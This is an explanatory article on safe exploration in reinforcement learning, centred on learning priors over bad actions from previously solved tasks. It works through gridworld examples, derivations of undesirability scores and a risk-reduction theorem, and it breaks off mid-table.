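# Safe exploration with learned priors over bad actions in reinforcement learning

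## Why exploration does harm and what prior knowledge can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. The reward gives information only about the action taken, so the agent has to explore, or try other actions, to find the best one. An ordinary agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, which wastes a little time in a board game but can destroy a real helicopter.

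Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that addresses this difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, after it, or both. One approach is to give the agent a safety prior, which is knowledge the agent has before, or separately from, learning the current task about which actions to avoid.

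### A cell beside the water

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

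G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For example, a robot moves around an island divided into a grid of cells. The state is the cell the robot is on, and the four actions are north, east, south and west. The robot is on a cell with water directly to the south and the goal two cells to the east. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The robot is not waterproof, so entering the water gives −1 and also ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. This example is based on the "island navigation" problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments by Leike and colleagues, with simpler numbers.

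The optimal Q-function, written Q∗(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Going east earns nothing at once and 1 on the following step, so its value is 0.9. Going north or west leaves the robot three steps from the goal, which makes the value 0.9³, or 0.729. Going south is worth −1. The optimal advantage compares each action with the best one in the same state:

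A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − max Q∗(s, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call its absolute value the undesirability of the action.

| Action | What follows | Q∗ | Advantage | Undesirability |
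|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | one step from the goal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| North | three steps from the goal | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| West | three steps from the goal | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| South | water, end of episode | −1 | −1.9 | 1.9 |

North and west are mildly wasteful. South is more than ten times worse than either.

### What the beginner pays

The robot starts without this table and has to estimate it. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, begins with arbitrary values, say zeros, and corrects one entry after every step:

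Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the robot has just reached and α is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the estimate in the table. With α at 0.5, the robot's first fall moves the entry for south from 0 to −0.5, the second moves it to −0.75 and the third to −0.875. Each fall brings the estimate closer to the true value of −1 but destroys a robot.

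The most common rule for choosing actions during learning is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε (epsilon) the agent takes a uniformly random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest current value. Designers often start with ε at 1, so the agent acts entirely at random at first. One of the four actions on the shoreline cell, south, is lethal, so the robot steps into the water on 25% of its visits. The chance of at least one fall is 68% over four visits and 94% over ten. A smaller ε doesn't reduce the risk on the first visit, because all four values are still zero and the greedy choice is also random. After a fall, the greedy choice avoids south and the remaining risk is ε/4 per visit. At ε = 0.1 that is 2.5%, which still adds up to a 92% chance of another fall in a hundred visits.

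Raising the penalty does not prevent the first visit either. Whether the penalty for entering the water is −1 or −1,000, the agent adds it to the table only after taking the step. García and Fernández make the general point that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable, so it cannot avoid such states entirely without some external knowledge. More refined exploration rules, such as optimism about untried actions, mostly aim to cover the state space efficiently and take no more account of risk than epsilon-greedy does.

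Experiments support this arithmetic. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on the island for a million steps each. Rainbow is an improved form of deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, and its ε fell from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps. A2C samples its actions from a learned policy. Both solved the island, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. The agents received their current distance from the nearest water as side information, but neither algorithm had a way to use it.

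*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tests the same distance with deep Q-learning agents on four versions of the island, with different starts, goals and water cells. Without the distance, early penalties lowered the estimated values of all states together, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, avoiding the water but rarely reaching the goal. With the distance added to the state description, the agent gave low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells further inland, kept exploring, and found the optimal policy. This is a toy problem, and a real robot is seldom given such a distance. Still, it shows a second problem with learning from accidents alone. A neural network shares its weights among states, so a penalty in one state can also lower the estimated values of safe states,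 whereas in a table it changes only one entry.

### Learning one policy while following another

The behaviour policy is the rule that chooses actions during learning. On-policy methods estimate the value of this policy, including its random steps. Off-policy methods use the data it produces to estimate the value of another policy. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its update estimates the value of acting greedily from the next state on, even if ε is large enough that the agent will often act randomly.

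Q-learning's value estimates leave out the agent's own exploratory steps, which can be dangerous near a hazard. In a textbook problem where the agent walks beside a cliff with ε at 0.1, Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and keeps falling off because of its random steps. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, includes those steps in its estimates and takes a longer path away from the edge. The same difference appeared in a gridworld where a flask of whisky gives a small reward but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9. Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around the flask when its update rule was replaced with Sarsa's.

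Off-policy learning is useful for safety because it separates what the agent does from what it learns about. According to *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), an agent can learn about any number of policies from a single stream of experience, limited only by computing power. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes Horde, an architecture for robots in which many independent learners update in parallel, each with its own reward signal, policy and time scale. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits the reward of one task into several, trains a separate learner on each from the same sequence of samples, and combines their action values.

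When the robot on the island steps south, it falls into the water. The learner for the task updates its table with the environment's reward of −1. A second learner uses the same step to update its own table, Q_P, with a pseudo-reward, which is a reward that the designer or the algorithm constructs. Here the pseudo-reward is −1 for entering water and 0 for everything else, including reaching the goal. Q_P converges to −1 for south and 0 for the other three actions, so it records the danger but not the goal. Learning it requires no additional steps in the environment. Karimpanal and colleagues keep their safety prior in such a second Q-function, which uses some extra memory and computation.

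Off-policy learning lets an agent reuse its experience for several questions, but the behaviour policy must take an action at least occasionally for any learner to learn about it. Karimpanal and colleagues therefore require that the policy explore the states and actions sufficiently. If the robot never steps south, the second table keeps its initial zero for that step, which marks it as safe. Off-policy methods like Q-learning can also diverge when a function approximator such as a neural network replaces the table, sometimes even on simple problems.

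### The same dangers, task after task

Karimpanal and colleagues define a domain as a fixed set of states, actions and transition rules, and a task as a domain with a reward function. Moving the goal on the island creates a new task in the same domain. If the new goal is two cells north of the robot, the value of moving north is now 0.9 and the value of moving east drops to 0.729. Moving south still has a value of −1 and an undesirability of 1.9.

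An agent that learns each task from nothing (*tabula rasa*) discards what it learned in earlier tasks. It starts the new task with a table of zeros, so on its first visit to the shore it again has a one-in-four chance of drowning. If the island has twelve cells with one lethal action each, ten tasks have 120 lethal entries in total, and each turns negative only after the agent falls in by taking that action in that task. A person who had learned to fetch things from one end of the island would not need to fall in again before fetching them from the other.

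Copying the old table into the new task is a poor remedy. The robot would head for the old goal, and it would still step south on ε/4 of its visits, because the random actions in epsilon-greedy don't depend on the table. To prevent those steps, prior knowledge has to influence the choice of exploratory actions. García and Fernández similarly conclude that initial knowledge in general shortens the early random phase, but that preventing accidents in later exploration takes a further mechanism.

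The prior also has to be general enough to cover cells where the agent has never had an accident, without covering everything else too. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent in grids with water used one-bit danger signals to arrive at the written rule to treat water "exactly like a wall", which protects it at every shoreline cell. A second rule was to prefer any longer safe path to a shorter one that passes "near or through" the water. On the island, this second rule would forbid the robot's best route, even though moving east is harmless. Forbidding a safe action is a false alarm, while classifying a bad action as safe is a missed danger, and every safety prior involves a tradeoff between the two.

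### Two families of methods

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. Methods in the first change what the agent optimises, such as by maximising the worst case instead of the average, subtracting a measure of risk from the return, or imposing constraints. Methods in the second keep the objective but change how the agent explores, using either external knowledge (initial values, demonstrations, a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk that guides its actions. García and Fernández acknowledge that the families overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

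Chris Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning belongs to the first family, which changes the objective. It values a state as a mixture of its best and worst actions, (1 − β) max Q + β min Q. With β at 0.5 and the four values in the table above, the shoreline cell is worth −0.05 instead of 0.9, so the robot has a reason to stay inland. But before the robot has learned anything, every entry is 0, so the pessimism can't warn it about the water until it has fallen in.

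Mahajan and Seymour (2026) keep this division a decade later in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that connects the engineering methods with neuroscience, but they treat the two families as ends of a spectrum. The spectrum runs from solving an approximate problem correctly to solving the correct problem approximately. They also classify methods by which part of the standard learning scheme they alter and by which kind of innate knowledge they use, following a list of six kinds in Watkins's 1989 thesis. Priors, demonstrations and initial values belong near the exploration end, and Mahajan and Seymour judge them useful early in learning but liable to overgeneralise when the context shifts. They also describe a trade-off between safety and efficiency in both families, since an agent that avoids harm more strictly tends to collect reward more slowly. They cite theoretical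 results for this trade-off in particular settings and say only that it may be universal.

### Constraints and what they demand

The most widely used member of the first family is the constrained problem. It keeps harm in a separate account. Besides the reward r, the agent receives a cost c, and it must

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

where E denotes the expected value and b is the budget. On the island c could be 1 for entering the water and 0 otherwise. A budget of 0.01 would then permit roughly one fall in a hundred episodes, leaving discounting aside. A budget of zero would rule out every policy with any chance of a fall, and so every epsilon-greedy policy that visits the shore with ε above zero. The attraction is that nobody has to decide how many reached goals are worth one drowned robot, which a penalty inside the reward decides implicitly.

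Constrained methods require the designer to supply a cost signal that recognises the harm and a number for the budget. García and Fernández count the choice of this threshold among the main drawbacks, since a bad choice makes the methods too permissive or too restrictive. They also object that such methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. According to Mani and colleagues, this is because with deep networks it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never follows a forbidden policy during training, and an agent without prior information will probably break the constraint while it explores. The constraint defines which final policies are acceptable, but it gives an untrained agent no advance information about which actions cause harm.

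Karimpanal and colleagues object to requiring an explicit safety function, because one may not be available, and propose extracting the prior knowledge from tasks the agent has already solved. This spares the designer from specifying the function, but it moves some of the harm to those earlier tasks instead of removing it. García and Fernández note that, in general, an agent must first acquire transferred knowledge in an earlier task, and it can't always do so safely.

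## Finding actions that are bad in every solved task

A designer who already knew that water is the danger supplied the pseudo-reward for the island robot's second table, Q_P. Karimpanal and colleagues instead derive the pseudo-reward from the Q-functions of tasks the agent has already solved. If an action is bad whichever goal the agent pursues, the cause probably lies in the domain, and a new task in the same domain will share it.

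### Sorting rewards by their sign

In an earlier paper, *Decoupled Learning of Environment Characteristics for Safe Exploration*, Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues (2017) pursue the same goal more directly. They write the Q-function as the sum of a survival function, trained on negative rewards, and a task function, trained on positive rewards. When the task changes, the agent keeps the survival function and learns only a new task function. It then explores using only actions that the survival function rates as safe.

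They tried this on an 11 by 11 grid where the agent received +1 for each item it collected of one colour and −1 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the episode. Then they changed the colour. An agent that kept its survival network learned the new task about as fast as one that started from its whole old network. It also crashed less, so its episodes lasted longer and it earned more reward. An agent with fresh random weights did not converge within 60,000 episodes.

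The sign rule works as long as the designer uses negative rewards only for dangers. Many designers also give a small negative reward for every step, to discourage delay. In one of the test grids of Karimpanal and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.1 for an ordinary step. The sign rule would send both penalties to the survival function, which would then treat ordinary steps as harmful. Undesirability avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best one in the same state, which usually receives the step penalty too.

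### From four solved tasks to one pseudo-reward

The method starts from the optimal Q-functions of N tasks in the same domain. Suppose the robot has solved four tasks on the island. From the shoreline cell, the goals are two cells east, two cells north, two cells west, and diagonally one cell north and one east. In all four tasks, the best action on that cell is worth 0.9, and stepping south into the water is worth −1.

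Each time the agent takes an action a in state s and arrives in s′, the algorithm computes the scaled undesirability of that action in every solved task i:

wᵢ(s, a) = | Aᵢ∗(s, a) / max Qᵢ∗(s, a′) |

Going south scores 1.9/0.9, or 2.11, in all four tasks. Going west scores 0.171/0.9, or 0.19, in three of them and 0 in the task whose goal lies to the west.

To measure how far the tasks agree, the algorithm turns these N numbers into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes the normalised entropy H of the weights:

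wᵢ′ = exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ)

H = −Σ wᵢ′ log wᵢ′ / log N

H is 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches 0 when one task has nearly all the weight. The algorithm selects the state-action pair as consistently undesirable if H times the mean of the wᵢ exceeds a threshold t. The values for the shoreline cell are as follows.

| Action | Scaled undesirability in the four tasks | Mean | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
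| South | 2.11, 2.11, 2.11, 2.11 | 2.11 | 1 | 2.11 |
| West | 0.19, 0.19, 0, 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| North | 0.19, 0, 0.19, 0 | 0.095 | 0.997 | 0.09 |
| East | 0, 0.19, 0.19, 0 | 0.095 | 0.997 | 0.09 |

A selected pair still needs a pseudo-reward. With an optimal Q-function the temporal-difference error is zero in a deterministic domain, so the Q-learning equation can be solved for the reward that the environment must have given:

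r = Q∗(s, a) − γ max Q∗(s′, a′)

For south this is −1 − 0, or −1, because the episode ends in the water and nothing of value follows. The pseudo-reward is the weighted sum of the rewards inferred from the N tasks:

r_P = Σ wᵢ′ [ Qᵢ∗(s, a) − γ max Qᵢ∗(s′, a′) ]

Karimpanal and colleagues cap the absolute value of r_P at 1 and set r_P to 0 for every pair that the threshold excludes. They then train the prior Q-function with the ordinary Q-learning update, using r_P in place of the environment's reward.

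On the island, each task has a weight of 0.25 for south, so r_P is −1. The method recovers the designer's number without anyone identifying water as the hazard.

The choice of t affects which actions the rule selects. Karimpanal and colleagues used 0.35 in a tabular grid, 0.25 on an island with water and 0.1 in a simulated robot task with continuous movement. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Doan, Le and Ta (2025) reused the construction with t at 0.1 in grids with lava, and complained of many false alarms. At 0.1 the rule would select the robot's step west, which is merely wasteful in three tasks and the best action in one. This does no harm on this island, because the reward inferred for that step is 0 in every task. If each step gave a reward of −0.1, the selected step would get a pseudo-reward of −0.1, and Q_P would rank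 it below actions the rule did not select.

The discount factor also affects the scores. With no step costs, a step directly away from the goal wastes two moves, so its scaled undesirability is 1 − γ². That is 0.19 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.02 when γ is 0.99, so the same threshold can be strict in one domain and lax in another. As a rough guide, Karimpanal and colleagues suggest choosing t between 0 and |(r_min − r_max)/r_max|, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the domain. For rewards between −1 and 1, the upper limit is 2. Scores can exceed this limit, as the step south does at 2.11, because the formula assumes that the best action has the highest possible value, and the best action on the shoreline cell has a far lower one.

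### Learning the prior alongside a new task

The agent can do all of this while it learns a fifth task, because it trains Q_P off-policy on the steps it takes towards the new goal.

The agent must store the N old Q-functions as well as Q_P. According to Karimpanal and colleagues, computing a pseudo-reward takes at most N|A| queries to the stored functions, where |A| is the number of actions. With four tasks and four actions, that is at most 16 queries per step, regardless of the number of states. The inferred reward also requires the values at s′, but the agent can reuse them on the next step, when s′ is the current state.

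Coverage is the harder requirement. The agent can calculate how undesirable an action is from the stored tables without moving. To infer the reward, it also needs to know where the action leads, and in a domain without a model it can learn this only by taking the action. The robot therefore has to walk into the water once more before it can use Q_P to avoid it. If the island has twelve lethal entries, building the prior during the fifth task requires at least twelve more falls, and the sixth task can then start with the prior in place. A designer who kept a log of the first four tasks could avoid these falls by replaying the recorded ones.

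### How little agreement the rule requires

The entropy term is meant to ensure that an action's undesirability is consistent across tasks. A few made-up cases with four tasks show how much the term contributes. An undesirability of 1 means that the action has zero value while the best action has positive value, and 0 means that the action is the best one.

| Undesirability in the four tasks | Mean | H | Score |
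|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.955 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.46 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.915 | 0.23 |

An action that is best in two tasks and worthless in the other two scores 0.46, above the threshold of 0.35. Even when an action is bad in only one task, the entropy is still 0.915. The mean therefore determines almost all of the score, which is close to the fraction of tasks in which the action is bad.

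Suppose a delivery robot stands one step from a door. In two of its four solved tasks, the room behind the door is the goal and entering it earns +1. In the other two, it is the wrong room, entering it earns −1 and ends the episode, and the best action is worth 0.9. The scaled undesirability of entering is 0 in the first two tasks and 2.11 in the other two, which gives a score of 0.79. The softmax gives more weight to the tasks where the room is wrong, so the pseudo-reward is −0.78 instead of the plain average of zero. The prior therefore discourages the robot from entering a room that was the goal in half of its tasks.

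The entropy moves so little because of the softmax function. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if n numbers differ by at most δ, every softmax weight lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n. They studied attention weights in language models, but the lemma holds for any bounded numbers. When undesirabilities range from 0 to 1, each task's weight is between about 0.37 and 2.7 times an equal share. The entropy can move even less when there are more tasks. With a hundred tasks and undesirabilities of 0 or 1, H never falls below 0.97, and an action passes the threshold of 0.35 once it is bad in 36 tasks, even if it is the best action in the other 64.

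The entropy starts to affect the score when undesirabilities are large, but the results can be odd. An action with values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean of 1, but H drops to 0.19 and so does the score. The action therefore ranks below one with values of 1, 0, 0 and 0, although it is four times as bad in the one task where it is bad.

A simpler measure of agreement would divide each undesirability by the sum of all four instead of using the softmax. This would reduce the score of the half-and-half action from 0.46 to 0.25 and the score of the action that is bad in only one task to 0. A stricter rule would take the lowest undesirability among the tasks, which is the literal meaning of "bad in every solved task". On the island, this gives 2.11 for south and 0 for every other action. However, a single badly solved task could then hide a real danger.

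No measure of agreement can correct for unrepresentative tasks. Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Improving Action Selection in MDP's via Knowledge Transfer*, show this with a method that solves one task and then limits later tasks to the actions used anywhere in its solution. In their example, the first goal is in the southeast corner of a grid, so the solution uses only south and east. When the goal moves to the northwest, the agent can hardly reach it from most cells. They prove that the loss in the value of any state is at most √2γ/(1 − γ) times a measure of how much the two tasks differ. At the discount factor of 0.95 in their grid, that multiplier is about 27, so even modest differences could in principle cause a large loss. The domain prior can fail in the same way. If the robot's four solved goals all lay due east, the step west would score 0.19 with complete agreement.

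Sherstov and Stone remedy this by inventing tasks. They assign random fixed values to a small, randomly chosen fraction of the states, then learn another Q-function with those values held fixed, using the experience the agent is already collecting. In their example, the artificial task needs all four directions, even though the real goal has not moved. The same method could add variety to the tasks behind a domain prior without requiring more interaction. However, it would have to exclude hazards from the random assignment, since a high value on a water cell would make entering the water the best action in that artificial task.

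### Dividing by a value near zero

Dividing each undesirability by the best value in the state makes tasks comparable when one designer sets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and another sets a reward of 100. This works poorly in states where the best value is close to zero.

This happens in the tabular grid that Karimpanal and colleagues used, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision, which leaves the agent where it was, and −0.1 for any other step, with γ = 0.95. Ignoring the slight random noise in the agent's movements, the best value at a distance of d steps from the goal is 3 × 0.95ᵈ⁻¹ − 2. It is 1 beside the goal and falls below zero about nine steps away.

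| Steps to the goal | Best value | Scaled undesirability of a step away from the goal | Scaled undesirability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| 9 | −0.01 | 20 | 103 |
| 20 | −0.87 | 0.13 | 1.10 |

A collision has an unscaled undesirability of about 1 at all three distances, but the division makes it look seventy times worse at nine steps than at three.

Such inflated numbers may cause false alarms, and combined with the entropy they can also make the rule miss dangers. For example, a cell next to a wall might be 9 steps from one solved goal and 3, 15 and 20 steps from the others. Hitting the wall then scores about 103, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.1 in the four tasks. The softmax gives practically all the weight to the 103, so the entropy falls to almost nothing, and so does the overall score. Hitting the wall is bad in all four tasks, but the rule fails to select it. The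 same happens if the first goal is 8 or 10 steps away. Karimpanal and colleagues report that most of the actions selected in this grid were collisions, so the rule does find the main hazard there, but it should miss some collisions in a ring of cells around each goal.

The scaling also depends on how the designer writes the reward. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states, and it never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that potential shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. If the island's designer sets Φ to 0.8 on every dry cell except the goal, then in the task with the eastern goal the Q-value of east falls from 0.9 to 0.1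 and that of north falls from 0.729 to −0.071. North is still worse by 0.171, but its scaled undesirability rises from 0.19 to 1.71. If the designer shapes all four tasks this way, north scores 0.69 and passes every threshold in use, although it is the best action in two of the tasks.

Dividing by one constant per task, such as the gap between the task's highest and lowest Q-values, would still correct for the size of the rewards, and a single state with a best value near zero could no longer distort the result.

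### What the inferred reward gets wrong

The formula for the reward is exact when the Q-function is optimal and each action always leads to the same next state. Real domains often meet neither condition.

Suppose that, because of wind, a step east drops the robot into the water half the time and takes it to the cell next to the goal the other half. With a single solved task for simplicity, the step is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.9, or −0.05. When the robot falls, the formula infers a reward of −0.05 − 0, or −0.05. When it arrives safely, the formula infers −0.05 − 0.9, or −0.95. The formula therefore penalizes the safe arrival far more than the fall. No formula could do better, because, as Skalse and colleagues prove, an optimal Q-function determines only the average reward of an action over its possible next states. The inferred rewards do have the correct average, −0.5, and Q-learning averages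 over many visits, so Q_P still ends up with roughly the right value for the step.

The cap can distort the average reward. Suppose falling into the water gives a reward of −10 instead of −1, and a step has a one-in-ten chance of causing a fall. The average reward for the step is then −1. The formula gives −0.19 for a fall and −1.09 for a safe arrival, which the cap raises to −1, so the average becomes −0.92. A step that always leads into the water has a true reward of −10, which the cap also raises to −1. The prior is therefore almost the same for a one-in-ten risk of falling as for a certain fall.

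Source Q-functions that fall short of optimal create a different error. In a deterministic domain, the inferred reward differs from the true one by exactly the Bellman error, the amount by which the two sides of the Q-learning equation fail to match. Karimpanal and colleagues accept the inferred reward as a reasonable approximation when the Q-function is close to optimal. A small Bellman error means the inferred reward is accurate, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, find that it is only weakly related to the accuracy of the Q-values, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. If every Q-value in a continuing task is too high by 5 and γ is 0.99, the inferred rewards are off by only 0.05. The scaled undesirabilities can still be badly wrong, because they are divided by a best value that is 5 too high. A designer who checks only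 the inferred rewards could therefore miss a faulty selection.

Actions that the agent rarely tried are a worse case, because a trained agent has usually tried its bad actions least. Suppose the robot solved the task with the eastern goal without ever stepping west or south from the shoreline cell, so both entries in the source table are still zero. Both actions then have a scaled undesirability of 1. For south, the formula infers 0 − 0, or no penalty. For west, it infers 0 − 0.9 × 0.81, or −0.73, because the robot has learned from other starting points that the next cell has a value of 0.81. The harmless step west therefore looks dangerous, and the lethal step south looks safe. If the other solved tasks have the same gaps, the prior will contain the same mistake. If the robot had instead fallen in just once during each task, its entry for south would be −0.5, and the formula would at least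 infer a penalty of −0.5.

Even perfect Q-functions can give a selected action a positive pseudo-reward. Suppose a charger one step from the shoreline cell gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. Moving to it is much worse than going on to the goal in all four tasks, and its scaled undesirability of 0.78 passes every threshold. The inferred reward is +0.2, the same as the environment's reward. The cap limits only the size of the pseudo-reward, and no other step in the algorithm removes positive values. Q_P therefore gives moving to the charger the highest value of any action in that cell, and the prior favours an action that the selection rule identified as bad. Setting positive pseudo-rewards to zero would fix this.

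A deeper limitation is that the domain prior registers a penalty only if the robot could still have avoided it on the step where it occurs, so it can miss delayed harm. Suppose the step south leads onto a steep slope, where every action drops the robot into the water. All actions on the slope are worth −1, so none is worse than the best one, and every undesirability and pseudo-reward there is 0. On the shoreline cell, south is worth −0.9 and has a scaled undesirability of 2, so the rule selects it. But the inferred reward is −0.9 − 0.9 × (−1), or 0, because the step onto the slope itself carries no penalty. Q_P therefore ends up at zero all the way into the water. The survival function of Van Molle and colleagues would learn −1 on the slope and −0.9 for the step onto it. It sorts rewards by sign, so it registers the penalty even when the robot no longer has a better choice.

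### Actions that are good in every task

The same approach can find actions that are commonly desirable. Karimpanal and colleagues measure how far each action's value is above the worst one, Q∗(s, a) − min Q∗(s, a′), divide by the best value as before, and let the agent explore by taking the action with the highest Q_P. They report success in a version of their grid where one extra cell gave a reward of 0.2 in every task. This measure would be less informative on the island, because moving into the water is so bad that every other action scores high. North, east and west all score at least 1.9 in every task, regardless of the goal's direction.

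Other researchers had already developed this positive form. Rosman and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Action priors for learning domain invariances*, search the solutions to different tasks for actions that should be prioritised in a given local context, whatever the task. In *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021), the prior is a probability distribution over actions that summarises the policies found in earlier tasks. It replaces expensive expert demonstrations when a robot has too many possible actions to try them all.

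Karimpanal and colleagues consider their method more practical for avoiding bad actions than for following good ones. An agent that avoids a few bad actions can still choose freely among the rest, but if it always follows the commonly good action, it explores little else and may never find a goal that lies in another direction.

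## Blocking bad exploratory actions: the theorem and the tests

Karimpanal and colleagues use the prior Q-function, Q_P, to check only the random steps of ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration. Before each random step, the agent applies the check with probability ρ (rho), comparing the Q_P of the proposed action with the average Q_P of all the actions in that state. If the action is below the average, the agent keeps drawing random actions until it gets one that isn't.

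On the island's shoreline cell, Q_P is −1 for south and 0 for the other three directions. The average is −0.25, so the check blocks only south. Karimpanal and colleagues set ρ to 0.95, which leaves the check off for 5% of random steps. A quarter of those steps go south, so the chance that a random step goes south falls from 25% to 1.25%. They keep ρ slightly below 1 so that the agent can still visit every state-action pair, which Q-learning needs to converge.

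### A threshold that moves with the state

The agent compares each action only with others in the same state, so the same Q_P value can pass in one state and fail in another. Here is the rule applied to the shoreline and to five made-up cells.

| Cell | Q_P of the four actions | Average | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreline | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 | the lethal action |
| Inland, exact values | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none |
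| Inland, small estimation errors | −0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | the first action |
| Every action equally lethal | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | none |
| Every action lethal, one with a delay | −1, −1, −1, −0.9 | −0.975 | the first three |
| One lethal action, one damaging | −1, −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.3 | the lethal action |

The third row matters most in practice. Unless all the values in a state are identical, at least one is below their average, so the rule blocks something. With exact values, every action on open ground has a value of zero, so the rule blocks nothing there. A neural network almost never outputs identical values, so an agent that uses one will treat some harmless action as bad in almost every state. It will often pick the same action each time it visits a state, because the error comes from the network's weights.

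Where every action is lethal, no choice can save the robot, so it is reasonable to let the least bad one through. The domain prior would show four zeros there anyway, as it did on the steep slope. The last row is a real failure. Suppose a step west scrapes the robot over rocks, for a penalty of 0.2. Away from water, the rule would block that step. Next to the water, the −1 for south lowers the average to −0.3, so the rule allows the step west.

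A fixed cut-off, such as blocking everything below −0.1, would handle the third and sixth rows correctly. It would also block all four actions in the fourth and fifth rows, so the agent would need a fallback, and the designer would have to choose the cut-off. An earlier version of the paper by Karimpanal and colleagues used a rule that blocked only the action with the lowest Q_P. That rule also blocks a harmless action in open ground, but only one unless there is a tie. On a spit of land with water on two sides, it would usually leave one of the two lethal steps unblocked.

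### How much the check reduces the risk

Karimpanal and colleagues prove a theorem that compares the risk under this rule with the risk under plain epsilon-greedy exploration. The comparison depends on C, which they call the correctness of the prior. C is the share of truly unsafe actions that the prior flags, so false alarms don't affect it. Suppose an island has 12 lethal state-action pairs and the prior flags 15 pairs, 4 of them false alarms. The other 11 are lethal, so C is 11/12, or about 0.92.

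Let U be the number of unsafe actions among the |A| actions in a state. An epsilon-greedy agent explores with probability ε and then picks an unsafe action with probability U/|A|, so its risk on each visit is

εU/|A|

With the check, there are two ways to take an unsafe exploratory action. The check may be off, which has probability 1 − ρ and leaves the risk at U/|A|. Or the check may be on, in which case the agent chooses evenly among the |A| − U actions that remain, and an average of U(1 − C) of these are unsafe actions that the prior missed. The total is

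ε(1 − ρ)U/|A| + ερU(1 − C)/(|A| − U)

Dividing the second risk by the first gives the theorem:

relative risk = 1 − ρ(|A|C − U)/(|A| − U)

For four actions, one of them lethal, and ρ at 0.95, the results are as follows.

| Correctness C | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.32 |

A perfect prior removes 95% of the risk, and one that flags half the dangers removes about a third. At C = 0.25 the prior is useless, because flagging one action in each state at random would work equally well. Below 0.25, exploring with the prior is more dangerous than exploring without one.

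These figures are averages over states. In a single state with one lethal action, the prior either flags that action or misses it, so the relative risk is either 0.05 or 1.32. A correctness of 0.9 means nine states at 0.05 for every one at 1.32. If the robot visits them all equally often, the one state where the prior misses the lethal action accounts for three quarters of the remaining falls. Karimpanal and colleagues also define "unsafe" to match their rule, as having a Q_P below the state's average. The theorem therefore applies to drowning only if the below-average actions are the ones that drown the robot.

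### False alarms can add to the danger

The proof assumes that the prior flags exactly U actions, although the theorem doesn't state this. The assumption is needed because the denominator |A| − U is the number of actions left after the agent removes the flagged ones. For every dangerous action the prior misses, it must therefore flag a safe one. So a prior with C = 0 is worse than none, because it removes a safe action and leaves the lethal one among the remaining three.

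It's easy to drop the assumption. If the prior flags F actions in a state, the same derivation gives

relative risk = 1 − ρ(|A|C − F)/(|A| − F)

When one of four actions is lethal, the risk depends on how many actions the prior flags and whether the lethal one is among them.

| Number of flagged actions | Lethal action flagged | Lethal action missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
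| 2 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
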